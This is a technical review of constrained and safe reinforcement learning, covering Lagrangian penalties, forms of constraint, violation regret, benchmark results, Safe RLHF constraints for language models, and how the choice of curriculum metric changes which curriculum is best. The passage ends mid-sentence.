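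The Lagrangian method therefore still puts a penalty on harm, and calculates its size from the limit. If the operator finds that penalty absurd, the limit probably needs to change. A zero-crash rule can imply an extreme penalty. If even the long route had a one-in-a-million crash risk, λ would rise to about 70 million, which would keep the robot in the depot.

### What should the limit apply to?

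*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven forms of safety limit. The choice of form can reverse which of two policies counts as safe. Suppose the limit applies to the number of seconds the robot spends on the pavement. Policy A spends one second there on every trip. Policy B stays off the pavement on most trips, but on one trip in 200 it gets lost and spends 100 seconds there.

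| Limit | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of at most 1 second per trip | meets it (1) | meets it (0.5) |
| Any time on the pavement on at most 1% of trips | breaks it (100%) | meets it (0.5%) |
| Average of at most 5 seconds on the worst 5% of trips | meets it (1) | breaks it (10) |
| Never more than 5 seconds on one trip | meets it | breaks it |
| Never on the pavement at any moment | breaks it | breaks it |

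A limit on the average cost is the most popular kind, partly because average cost has the same mathematical structure as expected return. An algorithm can subtract the cost from the reward and otherwise proceed as usual. But this limit treats a hundred one-second lapses the same as one lapse of a hundred seconds.

A limit on the probability of any violation, called a *joint chance constraint*, is much harder to optimise directly. Some researchers instead limit the expected number of unsafe moments, which is never lower than the probability that at least one occurs. Meeting this limit therefore guarantees the original one, but it can be far too strict. Guaranteeing in this way that at most 1% of trips involve a violation would require an expected time on the pavement of at most 0.01 seconds. Policy B's expected time is fifty times that, although only 0.5% of its trips involve a violation.

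Prashanth and Fu cover limits on tail measures, including CVaR. For a cost, CVaR averages the runs with the highest costs, so it can catch rare but long violations that an average over all runs hides. For an all-or-nothing cost such as a crash, CVaR gives no more information than the crash probability, because the 5% CVaR is 20 times that probability when the probability is below 5%. Prashanth and Fu also warn that finding the best policy under such limits is generally impractical, so their algorithms improve a policy gradually without guaranteeing that it is the best.

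An agent can obey a strict limit on the total by tracking its remaining budget and never taking an action that would exceed it. If it may spend 5 seconds on the pavement and has already spent 3, its next action may use at most 2. Wachi and colleagues use this to turn a limit on the whole episode into one on each step. The agent's state must then include the remaining budget, much as the state of an agent that optimises CVaR must include its return so far.

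Limits that apply at every step suit harms that a single lapse can cause, such as damage from excessive motor force. They can also vary during an episode, as a speed limit does along a road. Kushwaha and colleagues note that designers often enforce them with a separate safety filter, which checks each action before the agent carries it out. Some researchers also require the agent to always be able to return to a safe starting state, because an allowed action can still lead to a state with no safe way out.

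The form of the limit also tends to determine whether the agent is guaranteed to be safe during training. Wachi and colleagues list several methods for learning through live interaction under a limit on expected total cost, and only one of them guarantees safety during training. Nine of the ten methods they list for limits that must hold with certainty at every step provide that guarantee. These stricter limits usually reduce return, and an agent can't obey them from the start without some prior knowledge of which actions are safe.

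### Adding up the violations

A limit that applies only to the finished policy ignores harm done while learning. *Violation regret* adds that harm up. If the agent follows policy π<sub>*k*</sub> in episode *k*, its violation regret over *K* episodes is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[C] - d\,\right]_+$$

where [*x*]<sub>+</sub> is *x* if *x* is positive and zero otherwise. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, contrast this with a sum that leaves out the brackets' positive-part rule. In that weaker version, an episode below the limit subtracts from the total, so safe episodes can cancel unsafe ones.

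Suppose the robot spends its first 100 trips in an alley where it crashes 10% of the time, then takes the long route for 900 trips. With a 1% limit, the alley trips contribute 100 × 0.09 = 9 and the later trips contribute −9. The weaker sum is therefore zero, but the violation regret is 9. People in the alley faced ten times the permitted risk, and the robot's later caution on another street did not reduce that risk.

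Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that an algorithm can have zero regret in the weaker sense while being unsafe in every other episode. Lagrangian training tends to produce this pattern, as when the robot alternates between penalties of 300 and 450. Researchers have found such swings both in theory and in practice.

Efroni and colleagues proved that the violation regret of their linear programming methods grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. For their Lagrangian methods, they could prove this only for the weaker sum, in which safe episodes can cancel out violations. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) then proved a square-root bound without cancellation for a Lagrangian method, but the method was too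 slow for large problems.

The 2024 paper makes the faster kind of Lagrangian training settle down. It adds a small bonus for randomness in the policy and pulls the price slightly towards zero at each update:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; (1-\eta\tau)\lambda + \eta\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[C] - d\right)\right)$$

Here η is the step size and τ sets the strength of both additions. The full algorithm also caps the penalty weight. With the bonus, the robot's share of short trips falls gradually as the penalty weight passes 400, instead of jumping from all to none. Training can then settle near the even split. The additions shift the answer a little, so the designer has to choose τ carefully. Müller and colleagues proved that violation regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. It also did so in their tests in simple environments, where the unmodified method failed.

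The proof covers only tasks with a finite list of states and assumes that some policy stays strictly below the limit, which rules out a zero-crash rule. It also allows violations to keep accumulating as long as they become rarer or smaller. If violation regret over 10,000 episodes were 100, as many as 1,000 episodes could each exceed the limit by 0.1. Efroni and colleagues' agents explore *optimistically*, assuming the most favourable figures their data allow, so they may have to break the limit to find out that an option is dangerous.

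Violation regret also averages over a policy's random choices. Under the 1% limit, a robot that tosses a coin to choose its route before each trip has a violation regret of zero. One that alternates between the routes has a regret of 5 over 1,000 trips, even though both robots crash 10 times on average. An operator who objects to the alternation should arguably object to the coin toss too, and apply the limit after the robot has chosen its route, which would allow only the long route.

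### How well do constrained agents do in experiments?

Ray and colleagues' 2019 work on safe exploration introduced two tools that researchers still use: Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with separate reward and cost signals, and a Lagrangian version of the standard algorithm PPO. The CRAX benchmark (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) builds on this work but runs on graphics processors, which makes much larger comparisons practical.

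CRAX has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. In one, a robot pushes a block to a target without entering hazard zones. In others, a humanoid must keep below a speed limit or a low ceiling, and a six-legged robot must walk with some feet off the ground. Tomilin and colleagues trained each method for 500 million steps, ten times per task, and counted a method as safe if its final policy's average cost per episode was below 25.

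| Method | Treatment of cost | Settings within the limit (of 24) | Settings with the best safe return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | ignores it | 3 | 2 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | subtracts it from the reward | 12 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | adjusts the price by the rule above | 23 | 2 |
| PPO-PID | also adjusts the price for the size and trend of the violation | 19 | 1 |
| PPO-Sauté | adds the remaining budget to the state | 6 | 1 |
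| P3O | raises a penalty while the cost is too high | 17 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | limits each policy update and the expected cost | 20 | 6 |
| CRPO | alternates between improving reward and reducing cost | 14 | 3 |

No method was best throughout. PPO-Lagrangian was the most reliable at meeting the limit but often got little reward. In the second level of a task where the robot travels between goals, PPO-Lagrangian got a reward of 16.7 with a safety cost of 7.3, while FOCOPS got a reward of 73.3 with a safety cost of 24.6.

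Counting safe settings makes some methods look worse than they were, because it ignores how far each failure was over the limit. All five of PPO-PID's failures had costs between 25.2 and 26.5, barely over the limit, while the fixed penalty's 12 failures had costs from about 34 to 418. This is good evidence for adjusting the penalty weight during training, although Tomilin and colleagues used the same fixed weight of 1 in every task. In the easiest block-pushing task, that weight was far too weak and the cost reached 151. In the easiest speed-limit task, it kept the agent's cost to 1, but the agent got less reward than PPO-Lagrangian, which let its cost rise closer to the limit. A penalty tuned separately for each task might have done better, but the designer would have to search for each weight by hand, which a Lagrangian method does automatically.

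A strict formal limit can fail in training. PPO-Sauté, which uses the remaining-budget idea, met the limit in only six settings, and its behaviour depended heavily on how it discounted the budget. In three tasks, one discount setting led to costs of 84 to 102, while another kept the cost below 12 but produced negative returns in two of the three.

The ranking by return is less reliable than the results on safety. In the goal task, FOCOPS earned a return of 73.3 and unconstrained PPO earned 30.0, although a perfectly trained unconstrained agent would have earned at least as much as FOCOPS. Some of the gaps in return therefore reflect how well each method learned rather than how it handled cost. In the easiest block-pushing task, changing one ordinary PPO setting, which controls how far each update can move the policy, raised PPO-Lagrangian's return from 25 to 81 and put it ahead of FOCOPS,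 while its cost stayed close to 25.

Tomilin and colleagues also retrained PPO-Lagrangian with the limit lowered by 10 to 15 and raised by 10 to 35. The agent adapted to both, but it lost much more return at the lower limit than it gained at the higher one. The theory predicts that each relaxation of an average limit brings no more benefit than the one before, because the agent can always mix a stricter policy with a looser one. The robot gains 4 points per trip when its crash limit rises from 0 to 1%, another 4 when it rises to 2%, and nothing beyond that.

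On the easiest level, they also measured violations during training for four of the methods. They averaged the cost above the limit, giving no credit for staying below it, and divided by the limit. This is violation regret, scaled so that tasks can be compared. P3O learned fastest on average but violated the limit most in seven of the eight tasks. In the speed-limit task, its average excess was greater than the entire permitted cost. All four methods met the speed limit by the end of training, but only FOCOPS had stayed within it throughout, and it had barely learned to walk. PPO-PID violated the limit less than PPO-Lagrangian in every task where either of them violated it.

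All of these agents received precise sensor readings. When Tomilin and colleagues gave agents camera images instead, neither plain PPO nor the three constrained methods they tested learned anything useful in five of the eight tasks. In the other three, the agents earned less reward and had more trouble meeting the limit. A robot that relies on cameras may therefore do considerably worse than the main results suggest.

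### Limits for language models

Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. According to *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024), this training can favour helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness.

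*Safe RLHF* (2023) scores helpfulness and harm separately. A reward model scores how helpful a complete answer is, and a cost model, trained on separate judgements of harm, scores how harmful it is. The language model is then trained to maximise average reward while keeping average cost below a limit, with an extra term that keeps it close to its original behaviour. Training uses a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on the cost score that rises when a moving average of the cost scores is above the limit and falls when it is below.

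The limit applies to an average over all prompts and answers, so very safe answers can offset dangerous ones. Suppose the limit is 0, harmless answers have negative costs, and harmful ones have positive costs. If nine answers each score −1 and the tenth scores +9, the average is 0, which meets the limit. A model could also offset a dangerous answer to one person by refusing harmless requests from others. Counting negative costs as 0 would prevent this offsetting, and the average in the example would rise to 0.9, above the limit. The moving average allows similar offsetting between successive training batches.

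*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that change the limit. HC-RLHF (2025) requires a guarantee that the model meets its safety limit with high confidence. This protects against chance errors in measurement, but if the guarantee concerns an average, safe answers can still offset harmful ones. RAD (2026) uses a *dominance* constraint, which compares whole distributions of cost. In the simplest version, the share of answers above any level of cost must be no larger than in a reference distribution. If 5% of the reference answers have a cost above 5, a model with 10% above that level fails, however mild its other answers are.

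Other proposals change the method of optimisation. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing penalty with a fixed one. As the robot's routes show, a fixed penalty can enforce a limit if it is large enough and applies to the amount above the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the trained model unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates its answer. All of these methods depend on the cost model, because an answer that it wrongly scores as harmless does not count towards the limit.

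### A tutor that rewards activity instead of learning

A tutoring program can keep students busy without teaching them much. *MC-CPO* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) rewards a simulated tutor for engagement but limits activity that brings no learning. A separate rule blocks the tutor, at every step, from choosing any topic whose prerequisites the student has not mastered.

The simplest test has one decision. The tutor can choose an engaging but useless activity, which earns a reward of 1 and breaks the limit, or a useful one, which earns 0.6 and does not. The agent trained without the limit had an average return of 0.999 and broke the limit in 99.8% of episodes. The agent trained with the limit averaged 0.600 and broke it in 0.07% of episodes. A third agent was trained without the limit and then blocked from taking the forbidden action. It earned almost nothing because it had never learned to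 choose the useful activity.

This confirms that the method works as intended, but the gap between the returns follows from the rewards of 1 and 0.6 that Olukola and Rahimi chose. A fixed penalty above 0.4 would also have made the useful activity the better choice. The blocked agent's failure is more informative because it shows that a filter added after training can leave an agent with no good alternative. In a harder version with five topics and random learning, the constrained tutor still chose the useless activity about 30% of the time, compared with 93% for the unconstrained one.

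Larger tests used neural networks. With 15 simulated topics, the constrained tutor's return was 32.73, compared with 34.64 without constraints. With 25 topics, it met all three of its limits in eight of ten training runs. Olukola and Rahimi then built simulated students from the records of two real teaching platforms. With these students, the tutor met all its limits in only two of ten runs for the first platform and in none for the second. However, the students' estimated mastery rose more per episode than under the unconstrained tutor, by 54% for the first platform and 18% for the second.

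These failures are more serious than they first appear. For the two platforms, Olukola and Rahimi set each limit at 90% of the unconstrained tutor's cost and accepted results up to 10% above that limit. A run could therefore pass by cutting each cost by just 1%. These limits are also a poor measure of absolute safety, since they depend on how harmful the unconstrained tutor was.

The comparison with fixed penalties is weak. In the 25-topic test, penalties with weights from 0.05 to 5 gave exactly the same results as no penalty. Olukola and Rahimi explain that each step brought so little measurable learning that the penalty had almost no effect. That is a reason to check how a penalty works in practice, but it doesn't show that an effective penalty would have failed. One of the platform tests also may not be independent evidence, because its unconstrained results match those of the 15-topic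 simulation on every reported measure, apart from rounding.

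## Does the choice of metric change which curriculum is best?

Designers of reinforcement learning agents put together a curriculum of practice tasks because the tasks and their order affect how the agent behaves in the final task. Foglino and colleagues tested about 51,000 curricula in two simple games and scored each one with four metrics. Curricula that scored well on one metric often scored poorly on the others.

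### Four ways to score a curriculum

Let *G<sub>i</sub>* be the return of the *i*-th episode in the final task. *Cumulative return*, as before, is the expected sum of all *N* of these returns. In their experiments, Foglino and colleagues use learning regret, which ranks curricula in the same order. *Jumpstart* averages only the first *D* episodes:

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \mathbb{E}[G_i]$$

*Max-return* ignores the learning episodes. After every *K* of them, learning pauses and the agent runs its current policy *Q* times without exploring. If *Ḡ<sub>k</sub>* is the average return at the *k*-th pause, max-return is the best of these averages:

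$$\max_k \; \mathbb{E}[\bar{G}_k]$$

*Time-to-threshold* counts the actions an agent takes before its policy reaches a chosen return *g* at one of these pauses:

$$-\left(a_g(m_f) + \sum_{m \in c} a(m)\right)$$

Here *a*(*m*) is the number of actions in practice task *m* of the curriculum *c*, and *a<sub>g</sub>*(*m<sub>f</sub>*) is the number the agent then needs in the final task. The minus sign makes a higher score better.

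These metrics come from research on *transfer learning*, in which an agent reuses in one task what it learned in another. *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) described jumpstart, total reward, time-to-threshold and final performance. Foglino and colleagues replaced final performance with max-return because an agent's policy can get worse with further learning, so its best policy may not be its last.

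Suppose a delivery robot can go through one of three curricula, or none, before a final task of six episodes:

| Preparation | Practice episodes | Returns in the final task | Total | First | Best | Episodes to reach 60, with practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60, 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 360 | 60 | 60 | 21 |
| B | 15 | 20, 70, 80, 80, 80, 80 | 410 | 20 | 80 | 17 |
| C | 15 | 0, 0, 20, 60, 90, 100 | 270 | 0 | 100 | 19 |
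| None | 0 | 0, 20, 40, 60, 80, 80 | 280 | 0 | 80 | 4 |

For simplicity, the table counts episodes instead of actions and sets *D* to 1. Curriculum A has the best jumpstart, B the best cumulative return and C the best max-return, but the robot reaches the threshold soonest with no practice.

Which curriculum wins also depends on the metric's settings. If the threshold rises from 60 to 90, only C reaches it. If the final task continues and each robot's return stays at its last value, C matches B's cumulative return after 13 episodes. Taylor and Stone warn that results can depend on both the metric and its settings, and they recommend reporting several metrics because a method can win on some and lose on others.

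Foglino and colleagues match the metrics to three kinds of task. In a critical task, they use cumulative return or jumpstart, because both reflect the mistakes an agent makes while learning. In a complex task, such as the strategy game StarCraft, an agent may never find a good policy unaided, and its performance while learning doesn't matter, so they use max-return. In a time-sensitive task, the user wants an adequate policy as soon as possible, so they use time-to-threshold.

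Time-to-threshold is the only one of the four metrics that counts practice on the smaller tasks directly. It has to, because breaking a task into smaller ones saves time only if the agent learns all of them faster than it would have learned the original task. In a critical task, the practice takes place in a simulator and, as before, is treated as effort already spent. Practice affects the other three metrics only through what the agent learns from it and uses in the final task. In the example, A would also have the best time-to-threshold if practice did not count.

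Narvekar and colleagues call a comparison *weak transfer* if it ignores the resources used in practice and *strong transfer* if it includes them. They add that building the curriculum also takes resources, which researchers usually ignore because the time and knowledge people put into designing a curriculum are hard to measure.

### Every curriculum in four small experiments

GridWorld is the grid described earlier, where the agent gains 200 points for reaching the treasure and loses 2,500 for entering a pit. It loses 500 for entering a fire, 250 for entering a square next to one, and 1 for any other step. In BlockDude, the agent stacks boxes to climb over walls to an exit, and loses 1 point for every action. Episodes in both tasks last at most 50 actions.

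Foglino and colleagues built the practice tasks by hand, changing the size of the level and adding or removing obstacles. They deliberately included some tasks that would make the agent worse at the final one. A curriculum could use each practice task only once. With 12 tasks and at most four in a curriculum, there are 13,345 possible curricula, including no practice (1 + 12 + 132 + 1,320 + 11,880). They ran each curriculum ten times, for about half a million runs over four experiments.

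Each pair of numbers in the table below is the score without practice followed by the best score of any curriculum. Regret ranges from −1, for an agent that starts with the worst policy and never improves, to 0, for an agent that follows the best policy from the first episode.

| Experiment | Practice tasks (most per curriculum) | Curricula | Regret | Jumpstart | Actions to threshold | Max-return |
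|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, BlockDude | 9 (5) | 18,730 | −0.81, −0.35 | −49.9, −47.8 | 2,982, 2,749 | −10, −10 |
| 2, BlockDude | 18 (3) | 5,221 | −0.80, −0.42 | −50, −49 | 4,986, 3,828 | −14, −14 |
| 3, GridWorld | 12 (4) | 13,345 | −0.36, −0.19 | −2,284, −602 | 1,352, 316 | −50, 19.9 |
| 4, GridWorld | 7 (7) | 13,700 | −0.49, −0.28 | −2,624, −361 | 2,788, 1,644 | −50, 68.5 |

The best curriculum for regret reduced regret by 43% to 57%. Early behaviour in GridWorld improved even more but remained poor. In experiment 3, the jumpstart without practice was about what an agent would score if it fell into a pit in nine out of ten early episodes. The best curriculum improved this to the equivalent of a fall in roughly one in four.

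The max-return of −50 in GridWorld is what an agent scores by wandering for 50 steps without meeting a hazard or finding the treasure. Agents without practice therefore seem to have learned only to avoid hazards. Even with the best curricula, agents did not reliably learn to reach the treasure. If every unsuccessful run scored −50, the averages of 19.9 and 68.5 mean that they succeeded in only about three and five of the ten runs, respectively.

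### A different winner under each metric

Foglino's doctoral thesis, *Curriculum Learning for Online Reinforcement Learning* (2020), is based on the same experiments and lists the best curriculum for each metric. The numbers in the table stand for practice tasks, in the order the agent met them. Each game has its own numbering.

| Experiment | Cumulative return | Jumpstart | Time-to-threshold | Max-return |
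|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, BlockDude | 7, 3, 20 | 7, 3, 9, 20 | 7 | 3, 9, 10, 20, 19 |
| 2, BlockDude | 5, 17, 15 | 4, 17, 11 | 1 | 1, 2, 7 |
| 3, GridWorld | 6, 15, 5, 1 | 6, 3, 2, 8 | 1 | 10, 4, 5, 6 |
| 4, GridWorld | 1, 13, 9, 17, 7 | 13, 17, 1, 7, 9, 6, 11 | 17 | 1, 11, 9, 17, 13, 7 |

The best curriculum's length varies greatly with the metric. In experiment 4, the best curriculum for time-to-threshold has 50 episodes of practice, the best for cumulative return has 630, and the best for jumpstart uses all seven tasks and has 1,010. A designer who wanted a safe start but chose the curriculum by time-to-threshold would have stopped practice after 50 episodes instead of 1,010.

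Part of this difference comes from how Foglino and colleagues set up the practice. Each task had a fixed length, between 20 and 300 episodes, which was enough for most agents to learn it from scratch. An agent that already had most of the skills it needed still had to complete every episode, so each extra task counted in full towards time-to-threshold. In experiments 1 and 3, skipping practice ranked third on that metric. *Curriculum Learning with a Progression Function* (2020) describes a more flexible approach, in which the task gets harder on a schedule, for example linearly up to a chosen time step. If designers could shorten the practice in this way, longer curricula might do better on time-to-threshold.

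Two metrics can also have different winners without being in serious conflict. In experiment 1, the best curriculum for cumulative return ranked third out of 18,730 for jumpstart, and it differs from the jumpstart winner by only one task. In BlockDude, agents with no practice reached the same max-return as agents with the best curriculum, so the max-return winners there are only some of the many that tied. Chance also affects the list, since the best of thousands of curricula, each with ten runs, is likely to have been lucky. In experiment 1, one search method found a curriculum with a jumpstart of −47.3, better than the supposed best of −47.8, so at least one of those figures must be unreliable.

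A set of scatter plots in the thesis gives better evidence that the metrics conflict. Each curriculum is a point, with its cumulative return on the horizontal axis and a second metric on the vertical axis, so a curriculum that does well on both is in the top right corner. When the second metric is jumpstart, this corner is empty in both GridWorld experiments and contains a few curricula in BlockDude. When it is time-to-threshold, the corner contains only a minority of curricula in experiments 1, 2 and 4, but many in experiment 3.

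The conflict with jumpstart is more surprising because jumpstart is the same sum over fewer episodes. Foglino explains that an agent may start with a good policy and quickly forget it once it starts learning the final task. An agent can also start badly but have learned something that helps it improve fast. Foglino concludes that designers cannot assume the two metrics improve together. This seems right for GridWorld, but Foglino judged the overlap from the plots and did not report how much cumulative return is lost by choosing the curriculum with the best jumpstart, so it is unclear how much choosing the wrong metric matters in practice.

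### Which metric is hardest to optimise?

The 2019 paper and the thesis differ on which metrics are hardest and easiest to optimise. In the paper, Foglino and colleagues found regret the hardest and time-to-threshold the easiest. One chapter of the thesis ranks jumpstart as the hardest and max-return as the easiest, but a later chapter agrees with the paper that time-to-threshold is the easiest.

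The answers differ because they come from different tests. For the ranking in the thesis, Foglino sorted the curricula from best to worst under each metric and looked at how quickly the scores fell. Scores fell fastest under jumpstart, so few curricula came close to the best one. Under max-return, most curricula scored above 70% on a scale from the worst curriculum to the best, so one picked at random would probably do well.

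The simplest search method in the 2019 paper, *greedy search*, starts with the best single practice task and keeps adding whichever task improves the score most until no addition helps. It found the best curriculum for time-to-threshold in all four experiments after trying between 12 and 36 curricula. This was easy because the best curriculum always consisted of a single task.

How hard a metric is to optimise seems to depend on the task at least as much as on the metric. In experiment 4, the best of five search methods achieved 52% of the possible improvement in regret and 84% in jumpstart, but in experiment 2 the figures were 97% and 64%. The published scores therefore do not show which metric is hardest to optimise.

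Foglino also criticises time-to-threshold for leaving out the actions used to search for a curriculum. In experiment 3, the best curriculum saves an agent about 1,000 actions. Greedy search tried 24 curricula to find it, with ten runs each, and the runs averaged at least 316 actions. The search therefore used more than 75,000 actions to save 1,000, which makes sense only if many agents will use the same curriculum. For cumulative return, the actions used in the search matter less, as long as the search takes place in a simulator and the curriculum prevents real accidents.

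### A search method for cumulative return

Nobody can test every curriculum when each one takes hours of training. Foglino and colleagues therefore designed a search method called HTS-CR, short for Heuristic Task Sequencing for Cumulative Return. It relies on the observation that knowledge carries over much better between some pairs of tasks than between others. It works as follows:

1. Train the agent on every ordered pair of practice tasks, and record the cumulative return it then earns in the final task. With *n* practice tasks, there are *n*(*n* − 1) pairs.
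2. Rank the pairs from best to worst. Add each pair's rank to a "head" score for its first task and a "tail" score for its second. Low scores are good.
3. Make a list of the two tasks with the best head scores and a list of the one with the best tail score.
4. Build every curriculum of three tasks that starts with a listed head, ends with a listed tail and has another listed task in between. Then do the same for longer curricula, up to the maximum length, and test all the new ones.
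5. Add the next-best tail to its list and repeat step 4, then do the same with the next-best head, and so on. Stop when every task is on both lists or the budget runs out.
6. Return the best curriculum found.

Suppose there are three practice tasks, A, B and C, and the pairs rank in the order AC, BC, AB, BA, CB, CA. Task A comes first in the pairs ranked 1 and 3, so its head score is 4. B's head score is 6 and C's is 11. C comes last in the pairs ranked 1 and 2, so its tail score is 3, the best of the three. The search therefore tries ABC and BAC before any other curriculum of three tasks.

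The method focuses especially on the first and last tasks in a curriculum because their effects are easiest to judge. The agent has to learn the first task without earlier knowledge, and it applies what it learned in the last curriculum task directly to the final task.

Foglino and colleagues compared HTS-CR with three general-purpose search methods, each averaged over 70 runs. HTS-CR started slowly because it had to test all the pairs first, which took 306 evaluations in the experiment with 18 tasks. It still found the best curriculum in fewer evaluations than the other methods in all four experiments.

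According to the thesis, HTS-CR was inspired by the observation that certain tasks often began or ended the best curricula in these same four experiments. The comparison therefore shows that the method exploits a pattern in this data, but not that the pattern exists elsewhere. HTS-CR also suits only some metrics, because it skips single-task curricula and so could not have found the best ones for time-to-threshold.

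### Saving energy in a simulated home

Foglino and colleagues then tested HTS-CR on a more realistic problem. An agent decides when to run one household appliance in a building with solar panels. Once started, the appliance has to finish its cycle. The rewards are those described earlier, with a further loss of 10 points when the appliance uses outside energy. The simulation uses Pecan Street's hourly records of energy use and solar generation in real buildings from 2016 to 2018.

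Foglino and colleagues used five practice tasks, based on records from 2016, and ten versions of the final task, based on records from 2017. They used five of those versions to choose the curriculum and kept the other five for testing. The practice tasks can form 200 curricula of two to four tasks. HTS-CR found the one it chose after 37 evaluations, the first 20 of which covered all the two-task curricula.

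The baseline was *single-task transfer*, in which an agent learns the best policy for one of the five selection tasks and then continues learning in a test task. Agents trained with the curriculum earned a higher cumulative return and used 54% less outside energy on average. Since both groups kept learning in the test tasks, the curriculum agents saved this energy while learning, which is what is needed in a critical task.

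The baseline limits what the 54% figure shows. Single-task transfer is a natural baseline, but the paper did not report results for an agent that learned from scratch, one that practised on a single easy task, or a simple timer that runs the appliance at midday. In the thesis, Foglino repeated the test with one-day instead of one-month episodes and found that the curriculum also beat learning from scratch and practising on any one of the five practice tasks alone. Adding one of the selection tasks to the end of the curriculum made performance fluctuate widely late in learning, which Foglino attributes to the agent becoming too specialised in one building.

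The test tasks were also not fully independent. According to the thesis's appendix, the five test tasks came from only four buildings, and two of the practice tasks came from one of those same buildings. The agent may have benefited from having already seen that building.

The test shows that a good curriculum can increase the return an agent collects while it learns. Its main limitation as evidence about the choice of metric is that nobody compared the curriculum HTS-CR chose for cumulative return with one chosen for jumpstart, max-return or time-to-threshold. In the thesis, HTS-CR's curriculum also gave the agent a clear advantage in the first episodes, so a designer who had chosen by jumpstart might have done just as well in this task.

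### Has later work found the same conflict?

These are small studies from 2019 and 2020, with two simple games and one household appliance. Many researchers still use time-to-threshold. *Automaton-Guided Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023) uses it to define the best curriculum and counts the actions in every practice task. *Curriculum reinforcement learning with measurable task representation learning* (2026) also compares methods by how soon they reach a chosen return in the final task.

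In some tasks, the metrics agree. *ACDC* (2026), a paper on training robots to handle objects, reports both time-to-threshold and a version of regret that adds up the failure rate over training, and its method came first on both. With a simulated robot hand, it reached the required success rate after 5 rounds of training, compared with 35 for the next best method. This is only weak evidence against a conflict, because a method that learns seven times as fast as the next best will usually lead on both metrics. The conflict in GridWorld appeared among curricula for the same learning algorithm.

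*The Fallacy of Minimizing Cumulative Regret in the Sequential Task Setting* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect a conflict between collecting high reward during learning and gaining knowledge that is useful afterwards. It considers an agent that learns one task and then proposes a policy for a second. Any agent with sublinear regret in the first task gradually stops exploring, so it learns little about the actions it has stopped taking. The paper derives a lower bound which implies that an agent with very low regret in the first task cannot propose the best possible policy for the second. For example, a delivery robot that quickly settles on the long route will have few crashes, but only a rough estimate of the crash rate on the short route. If the operator later changes the penalty for a crash, the robot may choose the wrong route.

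A reward total can mislead when it covers the wrong episodes. *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) trains agents to cross a burning forest on an eight-by-eight grid, using six maps of increasing difficulty. Some agents spent all 300,000 training steps on a single map. On four of the five easier maps, these agents collected more reward during training than agents that went through a curriculum, but they never reached the goal when tested on the hardest map. Four of the five curricula produced agents that reached it every time, while the fifth, which used only the two hardest maps, produced one that always failed.

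The reward total in this experiment includes reward from practice, so an agent can raise it by staying on an easy map. Foglino and colleagues' cumulative return avoids this problem because it counts only episodes in the final task. The paper on the forest experiment also warns that cumulative reward may not reflect the quality of a policy, and it reports the success rate as well.

Work on language models suggests a similar split between learning speed and final performance. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) compares ways of ordering training examples in mathematics. Orderings based on the model's internal state mainly affected how quickly and steadily it learned, while orderings based on the task affected its final performance. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) found that going from easy to hard problems did not consistently improve final performance in deductive reasoning. The number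 of training steps was fixed, so the experiments could not show whether this order made learning faster. Someone who looked only at final performance might therefore reject a curriculum that would do well on time-to-threshold.

None of these later papers repeats the exhaustive comparison of choosing the best curriculum separately under each metric. The evidence that the choice of metric matters is therefore fairly good for small games, where researchers have checked every candidate curriculum, but indirect for larger tasks.

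### Optimising one metric while limiting the others

A designer may care about more than one metric. Foglino proposes optimising one of them while setting bounds on the rest, particularly for real tasks that do not fit neatly into one of the three situations. For a critical task, this could mean

$$\max_{c}\; \text{cumulative return}(c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{jumpstart}(c) \ge j, \quad \text{max-return}(c) \ge m$$

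where the designer chooses the minimum values *j* and *m*. In the earlier example, curriculum B has the highest cumulative return, 410, but its first episode returns only 20. If the designer requires a first return of at least 50, the choice changes to A, which gives up 50 points in total for a better start. If the designer also requires a max-return of at least 80, no curriculum qualifies.

Foglino did not test this proposal, but it should add little computation to a search, because the same training runs provide all four scores and a program can discard curricula that break a bound. The designer would still need to check that the bounds are achievable. In GridWorld, a designer who asked for near-best values of both cumulative return and jumpstart would find no curriculum, because that corner of the plots is empty.

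Jumpstart is an average of returns, so good episodes can offset a disaster here too. Suppose a designer requires an average of at least −100 over the first ten GridWorld episodes. An agent could fall into a pit once, scoring −2,500, and reach the treasure nine times, scoring about 180 each time. Its average would be about −88, which meets the requirement.

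## Which curricula do best when safety violations are counted?

Foglino and colleagues' four metrics all depend on return. A designer can instead measure harm separately with violation regret, the cost above the permitted limit summed over training. Koprulu, Simão and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* to compare eight ways of choosing practice tasks, along with training without a curriculum. They found that a curriculum designed to raise reward quickly can lead an agent into the hazards it is supposed to avoid.

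### How practice goals end up inside hazards

In the maze, the agent starts in the bottom left corner and must reach a goal in the top row. It loses one point of reward per step until it arrives. A hazardous area lies in between, and the agent incurs a cost when it enters. A safe route runs up the right-hand side. Each practice task has a goal position and a tolerance, which is how close the agent must get to the goal. Practice goals can lie anywhere, even inside hazards or walls.

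CURROT, a curriculum method that Pascal Klink and colleagues published in 2022, chooses a new mix of practice tasks in each round by solving

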